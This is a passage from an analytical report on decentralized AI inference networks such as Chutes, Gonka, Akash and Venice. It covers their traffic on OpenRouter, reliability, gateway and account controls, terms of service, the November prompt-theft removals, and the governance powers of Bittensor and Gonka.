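OpenRouter counts only the requests that pass through it, which for some providers are a tiny part of the business. ABI Research puts the daily traffic of Fireworks, a conventional provider, at 15 trillion text tokens, while Vantage recorded 50.3 billion a day for Fireworks on OpenRouter in August. If both figures are about right, OpenRouter carried about a third of 1% of Fireworks's traffic. Fireworks was handling about 66 times as much text as the seven crypto-linked providers did in October.

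OpenRouter's figures also leave out much of Venice's business. Venice counted 100 billion text tokens on June 23, according to Galaxy, ten times its OpenRouter traffic that day. Galaxy says it may hold Venice's coins, so it may benefit if Venice looks successful, but the gap is plausible because Venice has its own chat app.

Adding up providers' own totals could count some answers twice. Miller notes that Venice resells access to other companies' machines, so an answer could appear both in Venice's total and in the total of the company that produced it. OpenRouter's figures avoid this because they count each request under the provider that OpenRouter sent it to, but this method also credits resellers with capacity they don't own.

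Many of the text tokens on OpenRouter don't come from paying customers. In its August estimates, Vantage assigned no revenue to providers that handled about 28% of that day's text tokens, including almost 1 trillion on Nvidia's service and 4 trillion under the label "Stealth". A rise in text tokens doesn't necessarily mean more people are using OpenRouter, either. EconoTimes reports that accounts OpenRouter classifies as agents produced 76% of October's traffic, up from 8% a year earlier. A coding agent may resend a long history at every step, so a few agents can produce as much traffic as thousands of people chatting.

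Figures for a single day are especially unreliable. OpenRouter listed 228.4 billion text tokens for Phala on one day in September, but Phala's total for the month was 1.5 trillion, an average of about 50 billion a day. In November, Tencent's traffic fell by 81% in a week, which raised nearly everyone else's share even if they had gained no customers. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all existing measurements of open-model use "incredibly imprecise".

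Still, the errors would have to be very large for the decentralized networks to be a major part of the market. But they could be many times smaller than their conventional competitors and still be useful to someone who has been cut off elsewhere. In August, the five providers that draw on outside machine owners handled enough text for 556 heavy users whose coding agents each read and write a total of 100 million text tokens a day. Adding another such user would have increased the amount of text they handled by less than 0.2%. A company that needs several trillion text tokens a day couldn't move to these providers unless they expanded enormously.

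### How often a request succeeds

*DICOMPUTE* (Kakkad, Khekade and colleagues, 2026), a design for distributed inference from the company behind the XDC blockchain, warns against inferring reliability from the number of machines. Thousands of machines can become unavailable at once if they all depend on the same gateway, login system, scheduler or network connection.

They give a simple formula for retries. If each attempt fails with probability p, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − p^k. Adding a shared gateway gives:

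```
share of requests that succeed = gateway uptime × (1 − p^k)
```

If each machine fails 5% of the time and the gateway tries up to three of them, at least one will succeed 99.99% of the time. But if the gateway works only 99% of the time, which means about 88 hours of downtime a year, the customer's success rate is just under 99%, and adding machines can't raise it above 99%.

Chutes can be available only when its operator's own server is up. A Gonka customer can switch brokers if one goes down, but the brokers share a blockchain and hosts that may all run the same software. Kakkad and colleagues point out that failures are rarely independent, because a software bug, a regional outage or a surge in demand can affect many machines at once.

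Retries also take time. In the example, one request in 20 has to wait for at least one failed attempt, so the slowest 5% of answers could be much slower than average. A long prompt adds to the delay because the second machine has to process all of it again. Kakkad and colleagues therefore want tests to report how long the slowest answers take and how much work is repeated, as well as the share of requests completed. They haven't yet published measurements of their own design.

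On Ambient, customers post a job with a price and a deadline, and machine owners, called miners, bid for it. The winner puts up a deposit and loses it if the answer is late. This gives miners a reason not to accept work they can't finish on time, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will bid.

OpenRouter, which is well placed to measure reliability, says it tracks response times, error rates and availability for every provider and uses them to decide where to send requests. By default, it also considers the price customers actually pay, how many text tokens a provider produces per second and how long the first one takes to arrive. The choice can change within minutes as a provider gets faster or slower, according to OpenRouter's routing guide.

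A provider's traffic on OpenRouter depends partly on its reliability, because OpenRouter sends less work to a provider that keeps failing. But traffic also depends on price and on which models are popular. Chutes raised its prices and dropped models while its share was falling, so the fall can't be attributed to poor uptime.

No one seems to have published a long-term independent comparison of uptime, speed and error rates for Gonka, Chutes, Akash and io.net. Lin and Zhang's test of BeeNet, in which all 32 requests received an answer, is too short to substitute for one, since a service that failed on 9% of requests would still answer all 32 in about one test out of 20. A useful comparison would send the same prompts to the same model on each network for several months and report every failure, including those hidden by a successful retry.

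Most of the available evidence on interruptions concerns changes in which models were available, not machine failures. Gonka supported five models in December 2025. In February it began counting only machines that ran Qwen3-235B toward hosts' computing power, which gave hosts little reason to serve anything else. In a May talk, Matveeva advertised Kimi K2.6, but by late November Gonka was serving three models, none of them Qwen3-235B or Kimi K2.6. Customers might have had to change their software at each step, even if the network never went down.

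Chutes has been moving all of its models to trusted execution environments. In its summary, the TAO Daily told readers to expect some short-term instability as Chutes dropped the models that couldn't run there. The switch may make the service more private, but customers who need the dropped models have to use another provider.

Venice could run short of capacity if its customers all used the inference it has promised them. It issues a coin called DIEM, and each one entitles its holder to $1 of inference a day for as long as Venice operates. Galaxy found that holders were using less than half of their allowance each week, so Venice can operate with less hardware than full use would require. If many holders suddenly lost access to other providers and turned to Venice at the same time, it would have to find more capacity or make them wait.

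Customers can protect themselves against most of these problems by using several providers of the same open-weight model. If two providers each fail on 3% of requests and their failures are unrelated, both would fail on fewer than one request in 1,000. OpenRouter switches between providers automatically, but customers can rely on this only while OpenRouter keeps their account open.

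## Gateways, accounts and routers

Chutes customers can't call miners' machines directly. Developers use two web addresses that Chutes controls, one for sending prompts to language models and one for managing accounts and keys. Anyone who wants a customer blocked therefore only has to persuade Chutes to refuse service, and doesn't need to find the machines.

### What Chutes knows about a customer

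To register, a customer picks a username of 3 to 20 letters and digits. Chutes then generates a 32-character password, which it calls a fingerprint, and shows it once. A customer who loses it can't get back into the account unless they have linked a Bittensor wallet, which lets them prove ownership with a digital signature. Customers who register this way don't give a name, an email address or a phone number. Those who sign in with Google or GitHub, or who pay by card, reveal more.

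The customer then creates one or more API keys. The middle part of each key is the account's ID number, so Chutes can link requests from the same account without knowing who owns it. Chutes also stores the account's creation date, dollar balance, usage limits and deposit address.

Customers can delete a key with one short command, for example after a leak, and Chutes reserves the right to suspend a key or a whole account. Neither action requires the miners' cooperation, and they may never hear about it, because their machines accept only calls that Chutes' validator has signed.

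Chutes therefore has much more control over accounts than over people. It can suspend an account without learning the owner's name. But if someone complains about a customer and can give only the customer's real name, Chutes may be unable to find the account, especially if the customer registered with a username and paid in cryptocurrency.

The owner could register again under another username within minutes, but they would start with an empty balance and break Chutes' rule against using several accounts to evade enforcement. Chutes might also recognize their IP address or payment source.

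Chutes offers an end-to-end encrypted mode, in which its server relays encrypted text that only the program inside a TEE can read. This makes it hard for Chutes to refuse a customer because of a particular prompt, but it can still refuse the customer's account because it has to know which account to charge.

### What Chutes' terms allow

Chutes contracts with its customers as an ordinary American company does, whatever the legal status of the network behind it. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), last updated on November 1, the customer's contract is with Chutes Global Corp., a Delaware corporation. Disputes go to individual arbitration unless the customer opts out within 30 days.

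Chutes also has a fairly ordinary list of prohibited uses. Customers may not create child sexual abuse material, help develop weapons of mass destruction, commit fraud, spread election disinformation, or write malware or exploit code. A security researcher who lost access to a conventional provider for writing exploits could therefore lose access to Chutes too. NEAR AI might allow that work, since its *Security Incident Report* (2026) appears under a banner that advertises "private, uncensored models" for finding vulnerabilities.

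Chutes doesn't accept customers in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Crimea or the self-declared Donetsk and Luhansk republics in eastern Ukraine. It also excludes anyone on a US, EU, UK or UN list of restricted parties, and any organization they own or control. Chutes screens accounts and payments to enforce these rules, and may also use IP addresses. Customers may not disguise their location with a proxy or VPN. Customers who think Chutes has made a mistake can ask for a human review.

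Chutes can suspend an account immediately "where reasonably necessary" if the customer breaks the rules, fails to pay, or creates a risk to the platform or to any person. It can also do so when the law requires it. It doesn't check prompts in advance, so it probably relies heavily on complaints and signs of unusual use. A customer whose account it closes normally loses any unused balance. If Chutes closes the account for its own convenience, it refunds money paid in ordinary currency but doesn't promise to refund payments made in coins.

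These rules set out what Chutes may do, but there don't seem to be public figures on how many accounts it has suspended.

The terms also give some power to companies outside the network. Chutes divides its models into those that run inside TEEs on its network's machines and "Standard Models", which other inference platforms may run on their own infrastructure. In August, Khan wrote that Chutes ran every model inside a TEE, so Chutes may have added the outside platforms recently, or it may have written the terms in preparation for adding them.

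An outside platform can filter or block requests and can require Chutes to suspend a customer's access to Standard Models without notice. These models have extra restrictions, including bans on sexually explicit content and large-scale political campaigning. A customer who lets Chutes choose a model automatically could get a Standard Model. To avoid this, they have to request a TEE model by name.

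### Gateways in front of other gateways

When someone uses Chutes through another developer's app, the developer holds the account, and Chutes may never learn who the user is. Chutes still requires developers to impose equally protective terms on their users and to act promptly when Chutes reports a violation, including by cutting the user off. If a developer with 5,000 users refused to remove one of them, Chutes could suspend the developer's key, and all 5,000 would lose access through that app.

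Chutes doesn't allow anyone to resell its plain inference without a separate agreement. An authorized reseller can hide its customers' identities from Chutes, but those customers must still follow Chutes' rules on prohibited uses and sanctions.

At least one other gateway can now use Chutes' machines. In July, Agar reported that a private gateway from dstack, a software project for running programs inside TEEs, could send requests to custom deployments on Chutes. The gateway checks that the machine is running the expected code before it sends an encrypted prompt. This gives customers another company to buy from, but the gateway isn't fully independent, because Chutes can remove any custom deployment that it reasonably believes breaks its terms.

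Venice is also a gateway because it resells access to other companies' machines, although customers may think it runs the models itself. Its encrypted models rely on the systems that NEAR AI and Phala use. Miller reports that Venice's server rewrites a header that stays outside the encryption in every request to these models. The header contains the key that the machine uses to encrypt its answer. According to the researcher who found the flaw, an insider at Venice could substitute a different key and read the answers.

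A server that rewrites every request can also drop individual requests. The upstream company that receives Venice's requests probably can't be as selective if it sees only Venice's account. To refuse one of Venice's customers, it would have to ask Venice to block that customer or refuse all of Venice's requests.

Venice also sells through OpenRouter, which puts another gateway in front of it. A request could pass through OpenRouter, then Venice, then the company that runs the machine, and any of the three could stop it. A customer with separate accounts at all three is much safer, because losing one leaves two others.

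A gateway operator can cut off individual customers by revoking their API keys. After an attacker broke into its systems in early November, NEAR AI found that logs had exposed two customers' API keys and revoked them. It did this to protect the customers, who could presumably get new keys, but it could have used the same procedure to remove them from the service. NEAR AI also had to restore access to its cloud service after the attack, so other customers had apparently lost access for a time as well.

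### Reaching Gonka and Akash directly

Any host in Gonka can receive a request, pass it on, run the model or check the result, so the network doesn't depend on one company's servers in the same way. Gonka describes these as temporary roles that hosts take on as each request needs them.

In June, Gonka listed ten public addresses through which a new host could connect to the network. Only four used its own web domain. If that domain stopped working, the other six would remain, and software that had already connected could find more. In Gonka's example, one node had connections to 50 others. A broker with an open session could probably keep working even if Gonka's website disappeared.

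To buy inference, a buyer must connect to the network and have an account on the list that the hosts control. Anyone can pay a fee to propose adding an account. Someone with enough GPUs to become a host could vote to add their own account, but they could also use that hardware to run a good model at home.

The number of customers who use Gonka without a broker is unclear but probably small. It can't exceed the number of accounts on the list, and some of those accounts belong to brokers.

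Akash offers much more direct access. Customers place orders on its blockchain, so they don't need a particular company's website. Once they have a lease, they can send prompts straight to the leased machine without going through a gateway that checks their account.

To get this independence, the customer has to choose the model, install the software and keep it running. They also pay for the GPU even when they aren't using it. A GPU at $2.20 an hour costs $52.80 a day. At Khan's August prices, that would buy 40 million output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Flash on Chutes. A dedicated machine might suit a company that processes text all day, but someone who asks a few questions would waste most of the money.

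Customers who want an ordinary API can use AkashML instead, either directly or through OpenRouter. An OpenRouter list from around May showed AkashML handling 2.2 billion text tokens a day, and Vantage's figure for late August was almost 12 times as high. Customers who go through OpenRouter still use machines on Akash, but they give up its main protection against refusal because OpenRouter can block their requests before they reach AkashML.

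No one seems to have published a count of customers who lease machines on Akash without using a website. Outsiders can count leases on the blockchain, but they may not be able to tell what software a customer used, and one customer can have several wallets.

### OpenRouter's removal of three providers

OpenRouter advertises more than 600 models from over 80 providers (Rašić, 2026, *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*). A customer can use them all with one account. They can let OpenRouter choose the provider for each request or set conditions, such as a low price or "zero data retention", which means the provider doesn't routinely store the prompt or the answer.

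In November 2026, OpenRouter removed three of these providers after the security company Dragos tested how AI services handled prompts. From July to November, Dragos sent about two million prompts containing unique web links and fake login credentials. No one else had these links or credentials, so anyone who used them must have read the prompt.

Dragos found that attackers had stolen prompts from three providers, including prompts that customers had marked for zero data retention. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that some of the stolen prompts came from requests that the provider had rejected before any model ran. A gateway can therefore expose even a prompt that it refuses to answer.

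Dragos also found that another router had been quietly forwarding some of its traffic to a marketplace where sellers recorded the prompts. It traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems it couldn't identify. Many customers therefore don't know which companies handle their requests or which of those companies could refuse them.

OpenRouter announced the removals on November 22, 2026, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers*. It also withdrew zero-data-retention status from 125 endpoints (providers' access points for particular models). It removed some of these as a precaution and requires assurances and further checks before restoring them.

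By December 1, OpenRouter had not named the three providers, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Miller writes that they are "apparently" AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

Phala's traffic on OpenRouter had grown from 1.3 billion text tokens a day, in the list from around May, to between 40 and 75 billion a day before Phala lost that traffic on November 11. At the ratio of spending to text tokens that Vantage estimated for August, Phala's customers on OpenRouter had been spending roughly $35,000 to $65,000 a day.

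OpenRouter had much less to lose than Phala, whose traffic was only 0.16% to 0.3% of the roughly 25 trillion text tokens that OpenRouter handled daily. Phala could still sell through its own gateway. OpenRouter made its public announcement 11 days after the traffic stopped.

OpenRouter had a good reason to act, since an attacker had breached Phala's systems, but the standard it applied is unclear. Together.ai also reported a leak of customers' prompts, from June and July. OpenRouter links to that notice, yet Together.ai isn't on Miller's list of removed providers. OpenRouter based the removals on its own investigations and hasn't published the details.

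All this cut off providers rather than particular customers. Most of OpenRouter's customers could get the same model from another provider, and OpenRouter would normally switch them automatically. Customers who had restricted which endpoints they would use were more exposed. If a model had six endpoints and four lost their zero-data-retention status, an ordinary customer could still use all six, but a customer who insisted on zero data retention would have only two left.

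Rašić recommends that customers vet providers and specify exactly which ones OpenRouter may use. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes customers more likely to lose service by accident. A customer who had allowed only Phala would have had no provider left on OpenRouter after November 11. Approving two or three trusted providers would be a reasonable compromise.

OpenRouter could also refuse a customer directly. It checks the customer's key before it passes on a request, so by closing one account it could end their access to more than 80 providers without the providers' agreement. The customer could still open accounts with those providers, but this would take time, and some of them might refuse too.

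OpenRouter lets customers use their own keys for some providers, including AkashML, io.net and, before its removal, Phala. A customer who does this already has an account with the provider, so they could send requests straight to the provider if OpenRouter closed their OpenRouter account.

### Chutes' plan for a federation

In August 2026, Chutes announced a plan to make its network less dependent on the company. Khan described a "federation" in which several companies, including Chutes, would sell inference from the same GPUs. In the example, there would be one company each in the US, the UK and Singapore, and each would follow its own country's rules.

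The companies would get access to the machines through a "conviction lock". Each would lock up coins and receive a proportional share of the network's computing capacity. The share would also depend on a score that builds up over time and unwinds slowly, which should discourage companies from buying a large share for a short period. A company could delegate its access to another in the federation.

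Suppose the network has 1,000 GPUs, and the US company is entitled to 500, the UK company to 300 and the Singapore company to 200. The US company is using 100 of its GPUs to run a model when the US government restricts the model. The US company stops serving the model and delegates its access to those 100 GPUs to the Singapore company, which can now use 300. The machines stay where they are, and customers in Singapore can keep using the model.

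It is less clear what would happen to the US company's customers. They would presumably need accounts with the Singapore company, which might not accept them. The plan also deals with restrictions on models rather than customers. If the US company refused a particular customer, it wouldn't need to delegate anything, because the customer could apply to one of the other companies. A US company might get into legal trouble if it deliberately lent its GPUs to someone else to serve a customer it was barred from serving.

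There is little sign that the federation exists yet. No second company seems to have opened, and Chutes's November terms don't mention the plan and still describe a service controlled by one company. Some of the necessary parts may be further along. In August, Chutes was finishing tools that would let outsiders calculate what code a TEE should be running, so that another company could check a machine without relying on Chutes. Bittensor's software already had a group of "lock" commands in July, but this doesn't establish that locked coins can give anyone access to GPUs.

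If the federation worked as planned, someone who wanted to stop one customer would have to persuade several companies instead of one. The reason for the refusal would matter a great deal:

| Reason for refusal | Chutes today | A federation in the US, UK and Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| The customer broke one company's rules | Chutes can close the account | The other two companies could accept the customer |
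| The customer is only on a US sanctions list | Chutes has to refuse | The UK and Singapore companies might be able to accept the customer |
| The customer is on a UN sanctions list | Chutes has to refuse | All three companies would probably have to refuse |

Each company would also need a way to recognize the customer. A username from the US company would be useless in Singapore if the customer chose a different one there. A name, internet address or payment details might work, but only if the companies collected and shared them. Khan didn't mention a shared list of banned customers.

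If each company could sign its own calls to the machines, a customer would lose access only after all three had refused to serve them. If Chutes still signed for everyone, it could block another company's calls, but it might not be able to single out that company's customers. To stop one person, it might have to disconnect the whole company, much as OpenRouter disconnected Phala.

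## Validators, subnet owners and chain governance

A gateway can close one customer's account. The people who run the protocol underneath it can cut off a machine owner's pay, drop a model, change the software or stop the blockchain. These powers rarely let them target a particular customer, but some could end service for everyone.

| Power | Who holds it on Bittensor | Who holds it on Gonka | Can it single out a customer? |
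|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring a machine owner at zero | Validators with more than half of a subnet's stake | No one; a timed hardware test sets each host's weight | No |
| Dropping a model | The subnet's operator, such as Chutes | Hosts, by vote | No, unless only one customer uses the model |
| Changing the software | Two of three keyholders | Hosts, by vote | Only a customer with an account on the chain |
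| Halting the chain | The approved block producers | Hosts with at least a third of the voting power | No |

### Scoring a miner at zero

A Bittensor miner with a score of zero earns no coins and will probably lose its place to a newcomer once the subnet is full. Validators who together hold more than half of the stake can force a miner's score to zero, because Yuma Consensus cuts every other validator's score down to theirs. Validators with a minority of the stake can only reduce the miner's pay, as validator C did to miner X in the earlier example.

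Validators score only miners, so they can't use the scores directly against a customer. A majority could threaten to give a zero score to any miner who served a certain person, but this would work only if miners could recognize that person's requests. On Chutes they probably couldn't, because every request reaches them through Chutes' server. Chutes itself wouldn't need the threat, since it can close the person's account.

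### How much stake a few wallets hold

In their study of 64 subnets, Lui and Sun also measured how few wallets could form a majority, using 6.66 million daily records of stakes and rewards up to February 12, 2025. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. In over half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets could form a majority.

Both authors work at FLock.io, another decentralized AI project, so they may have an interest in finding weaknesses in Bittensor. But the records come from a public blockchain, so others can repeat the calculation.

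The percentages are hard to interpret because they include former participants and miners. Some subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, but a subnet has only 256 places by default, so most of those wallets must have belonged to participants who had left. Many were miners, who don't score anyone and have little need for a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held a median of 66% of the stake.

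Lui and Sun also report a concentration index, the sum of the squares of everyone's shares. Ten validators with equal stakes would have an index of 0.1. The median for validators was 0.06, which corresponds to about 17 validators with equal stakes, nine of which would form a majority. The actual number needed for a majority depends on how unequal the stakes are, but it is likely to be much closer to nine than to a thousand.

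A validator's stake can include coins from many other people, who can move them to a different validator. This gives validators some reason to behave well if those people pay attention.

Concentration was lower in older subnets and in subnets with more wallets. These two patterns could be largely the same effect, because a subnet accumulates wallets as participants come and go.

On a Bittensor subnet, stake determines scores, while a separate group of approved computers produces the blocks. Someone with most of the stake on Chutes' subnet could therefore stop a miner's pay but couldn't reverse a payment or halt the chain. Lui and Sun call majority control of stake a "51% attack", but their comparison with Bitcoin is misleading because someone with most of Bitcoin's computing power can block or reverse transactions.

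Lui and Sun suggest capping the stake that counts for any one wallet at the 88th percentile, to make a majority harder to assemble. A large holder could respond by splitting its coins among several wallets.

The study's data end the day before dynamic TAO gave each subnet its own coin. Someone can now hold a large stake in one subnet and nothing in the others, so concentration could have moved in either direction. There doesn't seem to be a newer study of how many wallets control each subnet. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, covers 128 subnets up to March 2026, but its "stake" variable is the total amount staked in a subnet, regardless of who holds it. (Maymin co-owns a project that runs on Bittensor.)

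Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026) reports that Yuma, a subsidiary of the crypto group DCG, had passed $200 million in staked assets by September. That would be about 6% of the $3.4 billion at which Maymin valued all TAO in March, though the price may have changed by September.

### Who controls Chutes' validator code

Chutes' page on PyPI, a public library of Python software, links to the miner code and to the validator and API code, and Chutes lists the validator among its open-source components. Own Your Mind therefore appears to have been wrong when it wrote in April 2026 that the code for Chutes' miners, validator and platform was private. It based that conclusion on a repository that contains only tools for developers, and it may have missed the others.

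Some of the security software is closed-source, however, including the programs that check which model produced each text token, look for tampering in the miner's files and test the GPU. Anyone who wanted to run a full copy of Chutes would have to replace these programs.

Outsiders can read the validator code but cannot control what Chutes runs on its server. A competitor could start with the same code, but it would lack Chutes' signing keys and customer accounts and would have to persuade miners to add its validator to their settings.

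Other validators on the subnet can do some checking. A copy of Chutes' auditing program from February 2025 includes settings that let them submit scores to the chain themselves. The program needs an API key from Chutes, so it depends on the company it audits.

### What a subnet owner can change

A subnet's owner has less power over miners than a majority of validators does, but can still make mining much less profitable. Since October 2026, owners have been able to change how a subnet divides its new coins. According to Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order*, the owner can take up to 33%, validators can get up to 50%, and miners must get at least 33%. The split started at 18% for the owner and 41% each for validators and miners, and the owner can change it once a week. Cutting the miners' share from 41% to 33% would reduce each miner's income by about a fifth.

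An owner can also reduce the number of places on the subnet. Bittensor then removes the participants who earn the least, except for newcomers in their protection period and the owner's own entries. An owner with a majority of validators on its side could push an unwanted miner to the bottom of the ranking and then remove it by cutting places.

Owners can now lose their subnets. Arbos (2026), in *The V431 Upgrade*, explains a rule introduced in July under which people compete for ownership by locking up the subnet's coins. Locked coins build up "conviction", a score that grows with time:

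```
conviction = locked coins × (1 − exp(−days locked / 43))
```

This version applies to a lock with no end date. The current owner has an advantage because coins locked in its favor count in full immediately. Once a subnet is more than a year old, a challenger can take it over by having the highest conviction and passing a threshold. Originally, everyone's combined conviction had to reach 10% of all the subnet's coins. In August, Bittensor changed the rule so that the challenger's conviction alone must reach 18% of the eligible coins. A challenger who locked 25% of the eligible coins would reach 18% after about 55 days.

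Chutes' subnet could have issued at most about 9.5 million coins by early December. If all of them were eligible, 18% would be about 1.7 million coins, worth $18 million at the December price. Buying that many would raise the price sharply, because the subnet's pool held only about 3.2 million. The challenger would pay roughly $39 million if they bought all the coins from the pool and no one else sold.

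A buyer would get the owner's share of new coins and control of the subnet's settings. Chutes would keep its servers, signing keys and customer accounts, so the buyer couldn't cut off a particular customer. The buyer could reduce the miners' pay and hope that enough of them left to damage the service for everyone.

### Dropping a model from the list

Chutes decides which models to offer without asking miners or other validators. In February 2026 it removed four large models, including Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, from its Base subscription, according to Own Your Mind. Other customers could still use them. This is fairly close to choosing customers, but access depended on what they paid, and anyone affected could switch plans.

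Gonka's hosts vote on proposals. A proposal fails if too few hosts take part, if most vote against it, or if enough choose "no with veto", which signals a strong objection. The hosts can change all these thresholds by another vote.

A host's voting power is its active weight, so a host without collateral votes with only a fifth of its computing power. For example, if host A has a total weight of 30,000 and locks up nothing, while host B has a weight of 10,000 and locks up the full amount (500 GNK at the original rate), A has 6,000 votes and B has 10,000, even though A has three times the hardware. An investor who buys coins but has no hardware gets no votes.

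Gonka narrowed its list of models in two steps. An upgrade around the beginning of 2026 removed every model except Qwen3-235B and the much smaller Qwen3-32B. Hosts could still serve the smaller model during the changeover, but it would not count toward their weight under the new hardware test. Gonka planned to track how many hosts moved to the larger model and expected a second vote once about half had switched.

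That vote passed. According to Coinlive, from February only machines running a specified version of Qwen3-235B with compatible software counted toward a host's weight. A host that ran only Qwen3-32B would have lost its vote as well as its new coins.

Gonka had a technical reason for this. According to Coinlive, a single model and a common standard reduce the variation between different kinds of hardware, which makes hosts' work easier to compare. But the rule also favored hosts with large servers, because Qwen3-235B takes up about 235 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, while Qwen3-32B fits on one data-center GPU. The vote took place before epoch 180, when hosts didn't yet need collateral, so computing power alone determined voting weight, and the hosts with the most hardware had the most influence over a rule that shut out their smallest competitors.

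Every customer who used Qwen3-32B lost access to it. To use the vote against one customer, someone would have to find a model that only that customer used, then persuade most of the voting hosts to drop it.

### Changing the software

Bittensor has no on-chain voting. According to Bittensor's *Governance*, software upgrades and other privileged operations go through "sudo", an administrator's access to the whole chain. Three keys control sudo, and all of them belong to the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. The three keyholders are known as the Triumvirate. According to Bittensor's roadmap, they are trusted developers appointed by the foundation, and any two of them can act.

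Bittensor used to be less centralized in one respect. Under an older system described in its documentation, a proposal from the Triumvirate also needed majority approval from a Senate of leading validators. Bittensor has since removed the Senate from its software.

The keyholders use this power often. Bittensor lists six numbered releases for July 2026 and five for August. The rule for taking over a subnet changed twice in August, the second time partly to correct the first change, which had made a takeover cheaper. An upgrade can also defund a group of subnets without naming them. One in July sharply reduced the new TAO for any subnet whose coin falls below a price threshold that depends on the market.

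Releases now go through an automated process. Arbos writes that Bittensor tests each change on a copy of the live chain and checks that the upgrade the keyholders signed is identical to the one that passed the tests. These checks make it harder to slip in malicious code, but they don't let anyone reject a change that the keyholders want.

In April 2026 Covenant AI, a major developer that ran several subnets, left Bittensor over this arrangement. It accused co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the Triumvirate and suspending emissions to its subnets. Its representative, Dare, dismissed the three-member structure as "decentralization theatre", according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'*. Steeves replied the next day that he could not suspend emissions, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

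Both sides could be partly right. Covenant also accused Steeves of selling coins to put pressure on the company. A subnet's share of new TAO still depended on net inflows at that time, so a large enough sale could have stopped it without anyone using the administrator's keys. No public evidence settles whether this happened. Steeves's denial covered only what he himself could do, and two keyholders acting together could change the emission rules for any subnet.

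Bittensor plans to add a second stage of approval. Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026), updated in August, describes how it would work:

1. One of up to 20 approved proposers submits a change.
2. The Triumvirate has seven days to vote, and two of its three members must agree.
3. A group of at most 32 reviewers has between 24 and 48 hours to object. Sixteen seats go to leading subnet owners and 16 to the largest eligible holders of stake.

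The change takes effect automatically unless at least 51% of the reviewers vote against it within two days. With all 32 seats filled by different people, 17 would have to object. If 24 reviewers voted in favor, the change would take effect with the next block.

This would be a real improvement on two signatures, mainly because it would normally give people a day's warning. But the Triumvirate's members would get their seats through the same process, so two of them could block any attempt to replace them. The reviewers also might not be very independent of one another. Each wallet can hold only one owner's seat, but a team running several subnets through different wallets could hold several. In April, Own Your Mind found that Rayon Labs, the team behind Chutes, ran three subnets that together received about 23.7% of new TAO.

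As of mid-2026, Bittensor had not put the plan into operation. It warns that the review stage will have no effect until the seats are filled.

On Gonka, hosts must approve software upgrades by vote, which spreads the decision more widely. They still depend on whoever writes the software, because they can vote down an upgrade but would need other developers to write an alternative. The instructions for the new hardware test required hosts to install a program from a single account, product-science, and hosts that refused risked losing their weight.

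A software change could in principle target one account on a chain, for example by freezing a wallet. A Chutes customer who pays by card doesn't need a wallet, so there would be nothing on Bittensor's chain to freeze. Gonka's hosts could act more directly, by voting to remove a buyer or broker from the list of accounts that may buy computing power. They couldn't remove a broker's customer, who isn't on the list.

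### Stopping the chain

In July 2024 the Opentensor Foundation stopped transactions on Bittensor's chain after a thief stole about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. In May the thief had uploaded a fake version of Bittensor's software to PyPI that copied users' private keys during certain operations. The thief later used the keys to empty the users' wallets.

The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024) gives the foundation's timeline. The thefts began at 7:06 p.m. UTC on July 2, and the foundation noticed unusual transfers 20 minutes later. At 7:41 it put the computers that produce blocks behind a firewall, so no other computer could connect to the chain. The foundation could therefore stop every transaction on the network within 15 minutes of noticing a problem. When The Block published its report on July 4, the chain was still closed, and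 the last completed transaction was about 35 hours old.

Accounts differ on whether the chain stopped completely. BitcoinHaber's *Security Breach Forces Bittensor Shutdown* reports that a public website for viewing the chain had shown no new blocks for about six hours. It also quotes co-founder Ala Shaabana as saying that the chain was still producing blocks but not accepting transactions. These accounts could both be true if the website's computer was outside the firewall and therefore received no new blocks.

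The halt stopped the thief from moving TAO, but it also stopped everyone else. The operators of a bridge, a service that lets people use TAO on another blockchain, took a more selective measure. Manifold's *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) describes how Manifold and the bridge's team trapped some of the stolen money and prevented the thief from using the bridge again. This didn't require stopping other users' transfers.

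Control over block production has changed little since then. According to Bittensor's *Chain consensus*, only approved computers could produce blocks as of August 2026. Anyone else could check the chain and pass on transactions, but owning TAO or running a computer didn't allow them to produce blocks.

A block becomes final once approved computers with more than two-thirds of the total voting weight agree on it. If there were 20 computers with equal votes, 14 would have to agree, so seven could stop blocks from becoming final by switching off. Administrator access also includes the power to change the list of approved computers, so two members of the Triumvirate could replace the block producers.

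Within about a year, Bittensor hopes to let people who stake coins choose the block producers instead. The foundation could then no longer stop the chain by firewalling a fixed group of computers. Bittensor plans for the foundation to hand over block production, administrator access and governance together. This makes sense because elected block producers would offer limited protection if two keyholders could still rewrite the election rules.

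### Whether inference stops with the chain

The available accounts of the 2024 halt don't establish whether Bittensor's subnets kept serving customers. This was technically possible because miners do their work off the chain, so a gateway that already had a list of miners could have kept sending them requests. But new miners couldn't register during the halt, and validators couldn't submit scores.

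Chutes would have a good chance of surviving a similar halt today, because its customer accounts, card payments and requests don't go through the chain. Customers who pay in TAO couldn't add money, and miners couldn't sell the coins they had earned. At the full rate and December's price, 35 hours of miners' rewards on Chutes would be worth about $46,000. Many miners could probably wait a day or two for their share, but would be less willing to work through a halt that lasted months.

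Gonka's chain can also halt, because it uses Tendermint, a system in which computers with more than two-thirds of the voting power must agree on each block. Hosts with a third of the power could therefore stop the chain by going offline together. If one host misses more than half of the last 100 blocks, the network excludes it from block production for about 15 minutes. The host can serve inference during that time and still earns most of its rewards.

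A complete halt of the chain would be harder on Gonka's customers than a problem with one host. A broker with an open session might be able to keep serving requests, but hosts would have to trust that they would eventually be paid. Once the deposit ran out, the broker would need a working chain to open another session.

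## Payment, exchanges and sanctions

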